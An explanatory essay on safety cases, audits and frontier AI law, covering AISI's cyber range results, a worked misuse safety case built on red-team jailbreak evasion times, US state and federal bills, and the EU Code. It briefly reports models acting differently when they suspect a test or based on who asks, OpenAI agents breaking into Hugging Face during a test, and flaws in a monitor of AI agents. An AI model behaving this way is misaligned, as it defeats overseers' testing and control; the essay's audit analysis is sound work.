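In cybersecurity the argument is already failing. While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

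AISI has since provided stronger evidence. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how two OpenAI models beat the hardest of them, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and AISI gave them only that goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol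 failed every time.

After this result, OpenAI could no longer credibly argue that these models are unable to attack a well-defended network. The result doesn't show that they could break into any company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

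The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not show the ability to attack fully hardened targets successfully. The two organisations used different targets and may define "hardened" differently. Still, a regulator who had seen only Irregular's result might have accepted an "unable" argument about hardened networks, but would probably have rejected it after also seeing AISI's.

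AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so its result doesn't show whether the safeguards work. That question is now more important for models like these, and answering it takes a longer argument.

### A misuse case in full

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through such an argument with researchers at AISI in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume capability tests have already shown that the model could give attackers meaningful help. Suppose this is true of Tarn's model, which knows enough biology to help a novice attempt an attack with a pathogen. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A simplified version of their safety case, with invented figures, would have these parts.

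1. Top claim. With its safeguards, the model adds fewer than 5 expected deaths a year from biological attacks.
2. Setting. Customers can use the model only through Tarn's servers, where they must prove their identity and filters screen every request and answer.
3. Sub-claims. The only way the model could push the risk over the limit is by helping novices along one particular route. The safeguards keep the added risk from that route below the limit. Tarn will keep the safeguards in place and will correct any serious weakness within a month.
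4. Evidence. Capability tests and expert opinion support the claim about the route, attacks by a red team support the claim about the safeguards, and Tarn's written policies support the promise to maintain them.
5. Assumptions. The red-teamers are at least as good at evading safeguards as real novices. Their requests resemble those a real attacker would make. The model behaves in the tests as it does in normal use.
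6. Conditions for lapse. The case no longer holds if someone steals the weights, if Tarn makes a major change to the model or its filters, or if the estimated risk is heading over the limit and Tarn can't bring it down within a month.

To test the safeguards, Tarn gives the red team harmful requests written by experts. It records how long each member takes to get useful answers, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Banning the red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so Tarn adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned someone. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts.

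Tarn then has to convert these times into a risk. In the model that Clymer and colleagues use, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts each year, D is the expected number of deaths from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards make each answer slower to get. If a novice needs r answers and could get Q a day from an unguarded model, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The novice reaches the same chance of success, only later, and many will have given up by then.

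Suppose there are 10 attempted attacks a year, a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and the red team spends two days evading safeguards for every day of useful work. A novice would then make as much progress in 90 days as in 30 days with a model that had no safeguards. All the figures here are invented.

| Time the novice spends | Share of novices | Chance of success without the model | With the model, no safeguards | With the model and safeguards |
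|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 3.5 | 76 | 7 |

The model with its safeguards adds 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 expected deaths a year, which is below the limit of 5. Without safeguards it would add 72.5.

This conclusion depends on the red team's evasion time. Suppose the red-teamers were less skilled than Tarn assumed, and real attackers need only one day of evasion for each day of useful work. In 180 days, an attacker then gets as far as they would in 90 days with the unguarded model, so their chance of success is 1 per cent. In 90 days they do 45 days of useful work, which might give them a chance of 0.2 per cent. Expected deaths rise to 16, of which the model adds 12.5, or two and a half times the limit. The rest of the evidence in the case is unchanged. An auditor with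 limited time should therefore concentrate on the red team, and find out how Tarn recruited its members, what it paid them for success, and how long they had.

The assumption can also fail after release. If someone published a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets the model to answer any request as if it had no safeguards, the evasion time would fall to almost nothing and the added risk would rise towards 72.5. The rise would be gradual, because novices would still need weeks or months to use the answers. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that corrects problems within one month would have acted in time. The one-month rule would not help against an attack that needs only a few answers and a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

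Even a perfect red team would not make the 3.5 reliable, because the number of attempts, the death toll and the chances of success come largely from experts' estimates. If a successful attack would kill 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the AI model adds 7 expected deaths and fails. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The calculation is still useful to an auditor, who can see which figures the conclusion depends on and challenge those first.

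### What developers publish now

Developers already publish some of this evidence in system cards and similar documents, and laws now require some of it. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing. It says it retests the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and evaluates a model's alignment before using the model internally. These claims are useful for an auditor to check, but an outsider can't do much with them. To repeat Tarn's calculation for a real model, an outsider would need to know how long skilled attackers took to get past the safeguards, and they can't work that out from a refusal rate.

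Brundage and colleagues find that public information about frontier models rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or whether its conclusions apply more widely. It also rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A reader of a system card therefore can't tell whether a model failed a dangerous task after weeks of serious effort or after a single afternoon.

A risk report goes further than a system card because the developer uses its evidence to argue how much risk remains. METR reviewed one such report, in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might commit sabotage. A risk report is closer to a safety case, but the developer still selects the evidence, and most readers can't see the records behind it.

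### Reporting a test so that outsiders can judge it

AISI's account of its network test is a good model for reporting because it includes reasons the result might overstate or understate what the models can do. According to Zorz, AISI disclosed the router mistake, the missing defenders, the Windows protections it had turned off and the age of the software updates, all of which may have made the attack easier. It also pointed out that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results. Readers who knew only some of these facts might dismiss the result or exaggerate it.

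A reporting standard could require the same of developers. For a capability test, it should cover:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the tasks, and why failing them would mean that the model can't do the harm
- the tools, money, time and extra training that the testers used to draw out its best performance
- the number of attempts, with the failures as well as the successes
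- how well people do on the same tasks without the model
- the score that would have led the company to delay or restrict the release, which it should fix before testing

A report on a safeguard test would also need to describe the attackers' skills, their pay and their knowledge of the safeguards. Some details, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. A developer can give these to an auditor and tell the public that it has done so.

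Most of these items take a company little extra work to report, because its staff have to know them to run the test. But Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262, the safety standard that carmakers follow, so each developer largely decides for itself what to report.

### The Nimrod safety case

Complete reporting would not stop a company from writing a bad safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had completed a safety case the year before without identifying the danger.

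The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted by the London Review of Books, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the case mostly confirmed what they already believed.

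*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how officials signed off the Nimrod aircraft's safety case during a PowerPoint session, when 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found the same habits in other military safety cases, whose writers argued that the equipment was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors missed this because they tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A witness at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

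Tarn could easily do the same. After a year without a known attack, its managers might decide the model is safe and ask for a document to confirm it. Staff who wanted to keep the product on sale could then try different evasion times until the estimated added deaths fell below 5.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI safety cases are especially exposed to this because developers write them at the end of development. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that crash-free test flights would not be enough by themselves. AI developers mostly argue that a model is safe because they tested the finished version and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also fault the 2024 cyber template for placing evidence directly under a claim without arguing why the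 evidence supports it. They want developers to begin the case before training, keep a running log of hazards, and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases harm people's judgement and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. But the team behind the Nimrod safety case had years and a large budget and still missed an obvious hazard, so Greenblatt's worry is reasonable whenever the writer of a safety case already wants a particular answer.

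### Recording doubts and inviting challenge

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when used properly. He recommended that they be much shorter, that the people who operate and maintain the equipment help to write them, and that the armed forces call them "risk cases". He also endorsed advice from two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that the writer should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe, and identify where more work is needed. Following that advice, Tarn would state next to its top claim that the case covers only novices, that experts guessed the death toll, and that the one-month rule doesn't protect against quick attacks.

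Written doubts help only if someone acts on them, and a company that wants to release a model may not do so. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed that outside experts write an opposing risk case. Regulators would pay for competent red teams, so that at least as much expert effort went into the case against release as into the case for it.

Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave, who invented them, meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a fair point about the history, but the Ministry's decision is weak evidence about whether the proposal for AI would work. Haddon-Cave's risk case was the operator's own document with a new name and a better focus, whereas the AI proposal calls for a document written by an opponent. Britain did accept the need for independent scrutiny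 after the Nimrod inquiry, and set up a Military Aviation Authority to regulate and oversee military flying, as Defence Equipment & Support notes.

An opponent can only challenge evidence they can examine. Someone writing the case against Tarn's model would have to dispute the figure of two days of evasion for each day of useful work, which would require the red team's raw records, including the attempts Tarn decided not to count.

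## What does the law now require developers to show, and to whom?

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI would let an outside critic see a red team's raw records. The Illinois law comes closest, because from 2028 it will require the largest developers to open their files once a year to an auditor they choose and pay. California and New York require developers to publish reports about themselves but don't require an audit. A bill in Congress would go further than the Illinois law, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The European Union requires developers to justify their decisions to a regulator.

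The last column of the table separates checks on compliance from judgements about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What the developer must show | Who checks | What the public sees | Largest penalty | Safety or compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (lighter duties for others) | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | No auditor; the state can sue | Framework and reports, with redactions | $1 million per violation | Compliance |
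| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, plus registration | No auditor; the state can sue | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | Compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much the same, plus an annual audit | An auditor the developer hires | The above, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | Compliance |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | That it follows its framework | An auditor the developer hires | A redacted audit report | $1 million a day | Compliance |
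| FRONTIER Act (a bill), very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed assessor the developer hires | Also a redacted assessment | $1 million a day | Both |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | That internal controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator | Nothing specified | None | Partly safety |
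| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk | That the risks are acceptable | The European Commission, and usually outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Safety, on the developer's own criteria |

### Reports without an auditor

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are similar in design. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and place the heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and assess catastrophic risks, and each state's attorney general can sue them if they don't. The law firm Cooley points out that neither state requires an independent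 audit.

California and New York differ more over accidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They also put New York's threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in California. The higher figure may come from an earlier version of New York's Act, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois, which uses 50, as closely tracking the thresholds in the amended Act.

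Both laws give the developer the burden of production but leave the burden of persuasion with the state, which has to sue and prove a violation. An attorney general who doubts a developer's report has little to check it against except incident reports and employee disclosures. Under SB 53, Tarn could face a penalty for inventing its 99.4 per cent refusal rate, but it could choose the 2,000 questions itself.

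### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, keeps this design and adds an audit requirement. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

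Under the Act, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and pay fees from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor each year begin on 1 January 2028. A company that grows past the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may wait until well after January 2028 for the first report.

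The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
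- escaped the control of its developer or user

A thousand separate crimes that each injured ten people would not count, because no single incident would pass the limit.

In its framework, a developer must describe its approach to ten matters, including the capability thresholds it uses, its safeguards, the protection of its weights and the risks of using its models internally. Legislators did not set the thresholds or a maximum acceptable risk. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card.

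Illinois doesn't license AI safety auditors, but a firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but detailed standards don't yet exist for frontier AI safety audits as they do for accounting.

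The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to staff or computer systems, so a developer could argue that the auditor has no right to interview the red team or rerun a test.

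At the end of the audit, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, model reports and audits. The audit does not cover the separate sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially". If Tarn ran its promised tests before nine releases out of ten, one auditor might consider that substantial compliance and another might not. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe and explain any material deviations. A reader will often learn more from those deviations than from the overall verdict.

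The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It can make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify them. The auditor doesn't have to confirm that the summary is fair.

State officials can see little more than the public can. The developer sends them the redacted report, and if they request access, the Act grants it only "with redactions". An official who suspected that Tarn had removed the worst finding would have no clear right under the Act to see it, although the attorney general could seek the unredacted report in a lawsuit.

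The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A developer can incur it by failing to hire an auditor, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

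Companies may worry more about the published report than the fine. Cooley warns that audit reports could show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would help a company fix problems early, but it would also let the company fix embarrassing ones before anyone had to publish them.

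### What would a clean opinion establish?

Suppose Tarn promises in its framework to hold back any model that would add more than 5 expected deaths a year, calculated from its red team's results. An Illinois auditor could confirm that Tarn did the calculation and got 3.5. But the auditor might never check whether real attackers would need two days of evasion for each day of useful work, unless Tarn had also promised that its red team would be as skilled as real attackers. The audit is therefore more informative when a framework contains more specific promises, but the fines discourage developers from making them.

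The Act partly offsets this by requiring a developer to publish its framework and, within 30 days of a material change, the new version and a justification, so outsiders can see when a company weakens its promises.

Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section should therefore consider whether Tarn's claims about its model are true, as well as whether its records are in order. This could bring some questions about safety into what is otherwise a compliance audit. But the Act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so Tarn would not have broken the law if it had honestly and reasonably underestimated the risk.

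Illinois will also need qualified auditors by 2028. California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that may help supply them. SB 813 provides for designated independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, due by 2029. Developers would not have to choose their Illinois auditor from either group.

### A federal bill with two kinds of check

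The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both a compliance audit and a judgement about safety, and would assign them to different bodies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It has five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

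The compliance audit would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Counting spending brings in companies that the Illinois revenue test misses because they invest heavily before they have many customers. But a company that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would be exempt under both tests.

Much of the bill's wording matches the Illinois Act, including the phrase "substantially complied". The bill would improve on the Act by giving auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer would find it harder to pass an audit by promising very little.

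Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months. This duty would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on a client, so it could start long after the compliance audits.

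### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Under the bill, an IVO would judge safeguards adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This test is close to the earlier break-even calculation. If the possible loss is 100 times the benefit, a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous would pass and one with a 2 per cent chance would fail.

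The test requires someone outside the company to judge whether the risk is worth taking, which no state law does, but it has several weaknesses.

The test compares totals, so a developer could pass without adding a cheap safeguard. In the example with a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, release is worth 0.495. A filter that cost 0.01 and halved the chance of danger would raise that to about 0.74, so society would be better off with it. But the model passes without the filter, and the bill only provides for the IVO to recommend changes needed to pass.

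The comparison also includes all of the model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic risks, which are defined much as they are in Illinois. Widespread fraud would not count unless a single incident was large enough. A developer that predicts enormous benefits, such as cures for major diseases, could justify enormous risks. The fixed limits that Wasil and colleagues propose would stay the same however large the benefits a company predicted.

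An independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to rely heavily on guesswork, so two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions. The bill would require IVOs to submit their methods when they apply for a licence, which would at least stop them from inventing a method to suit a client.

### After a bad assessment

The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for softer wording in a draft that officials never saw. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate. A redacted report would be public within 30 days. If new information later undermined a favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within a week.

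Failing the benefits test would not by itself stop a release. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, not responding to its report or misrepresenting the response. It lists no penalty for inadequate safeguards. Tarn could receive a damning assessment, file a reply promising modest changes, and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might prevent this.

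Otherwise, the government could stop a model only with an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

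Under the bill, the developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of persuasion and have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary could issue a provisional order before the hearing, and in the most urgent cases without any warning. The developer would have to obey it for up to 45 days while the two sides argued, even if the evidence was unclear.

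A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. A suspended model could therefore return to use by default, much as a drug could go on sale by default before 1962.

This allocation matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the evidence can't distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance of danger from a 2 per cent chance, as in the earlier example, an IVO could report that the model fails the benefits test. The Secretary still couldn't act unless the risk was imminent, and would have to defend a finding of imminence with evidence that both sides agree is inconclusive.

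### Should Congress override the states?

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers under the federal law.

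The sponsors want a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte argues that the rules must keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation, and Franklin emphasises that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. One set of deadlines would be simpler for a company than three. But Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the three states use the same core template, so their rules differ less than "patchwork" suggests. Illinois would also let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if that standard included equivalent audits and incident reports. Congress could therefore remove some of the duplication without overriding state law.

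Overriding the states would also make mistakes in the federal law harder to correct. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the federal rules would not cover those models, and a state that required its own audits of them would probably break federal law.

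Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group objected that the plan did too little in return to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill was drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

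Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity test. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in late August Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September.

The bill's prospects looked poor that month. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9925 before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce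 it again.

### Promises to the White House

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

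An outside auditor under the accord is supposed to determine whether a company's controls work, which is harder than determining whether the company did what it promised, as an Illinois auditor does. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. That might be useful if the auditor can influence the standards, but it would then be auditing against rules it had helped to write. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline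 for finishing.

Illinois may unintentionally give these promises some legal force. Its ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk has no delayed start, so it should apply when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer that falsely announced that an outside auditor had found its controls effective could then face a penalty, even though it had no duty to hire the auditor.

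An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Companies may therefore feel some pressure to grant access, even though the framework is voluntary.

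The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to give its reasons in writing and publish its final orders, so the developer and the public would have more to challenge than they do with an export restriction.

### Europe's model reports

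The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer that disagrees must present its arguments to the regulator. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way. This requirement puts more of the burden of persuasion on the developer than any American state law does.

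A company that has signed must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before putting it on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the company allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would make the justification no longer hold. These are some of the main parts of a safety case. However, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

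The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could be important while qualified evaluators are scarce. The evaluators test the model, and the Code does not require them to audit the whole company.

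Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a hundred times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation. But the Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. If the report is weak, the model can still go on sale, and the Commission then has to build a case for removing it.

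## What does an auditor need to see, and how sure can it then be?

The European Commission can demand documents, and the Illinois Act entitles an auditor to the materials reasonably necessary for its work. What is necessary depends on the fault the auditor is looking for. Some faults show up in the product, but others leave traces only in a company's files or in its employees' memories.

### Nine layers of access

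The outermost layer is the product that customers use. An auditor who only sends it requests and reads the answers has black-box access. Auditors with deeper access still need to test the product, because nothing else shows how its parts work together in practice. If Tarn's phone app sent requests by a route that skipped the filters, an auditor who studied only the model in a laboratory would miss it.

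An auditor also needs access to a version of the model without its refusals and filters. If the public version refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, an auditor who can test only that version can't tell whether the model could have given good instructions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The raw text can reveal that a model refused a weapons request because it suspected a test, even though the refusal looks the same from outside as one any customer would get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR had access to raw reasoning. But raw reasoning may be losing some of its value to auditors. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found small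 differences in models' behaviour depending on who seemed to be asking. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones don't.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested but never writes this down, an auditor needs white-box access to detect it, meaning access to the model's parameters and its internal activity as it runs. The auditor can then look for a pattern of activity that appears during tests but not in ordinary use.

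Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on examples the auditor chooses. Suppose Tarn has trained its model to give poor answers about pathogens. If a few hours of fine-tuning bring the good answers back, Tarn only suppressed the knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights could recover it the same way.

An auditor can use training data and records to detect a worthless test. If Tarn's 2,000 weapons questions were in the training data, paired with example refusals, the 99.4 per cent refusal rate might only mean that the model had memorised them. The auditor might suspect this from the model's answers to new questions, but would need the training data to confirm it.

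An auditor also needs to see how the company uses its models internally. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Customers never use that system, so tests of the public product could not have found the vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

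Governance papers can show that a company is less sure in private than in public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

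The last layer is the staff. Tarn's files might show that every alarm about misuse goes to a named team, but an employee could explain that most of the team left in the spring and the rest read one alarm in ten. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

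### Why the public interface is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against purely black-box audits. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the requests that users will eventually make. Without knowing why the model answered as it did, the auditor has little basis for predicting how it will handle the rest. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately, so if a filter catches a harmful answer, the auditor doesn't learn what would happen if the filter failed. When a black-box test finds a fault, it gives the developer few clues about the cause, so the developer may train away only the symptom and pass the next audit.

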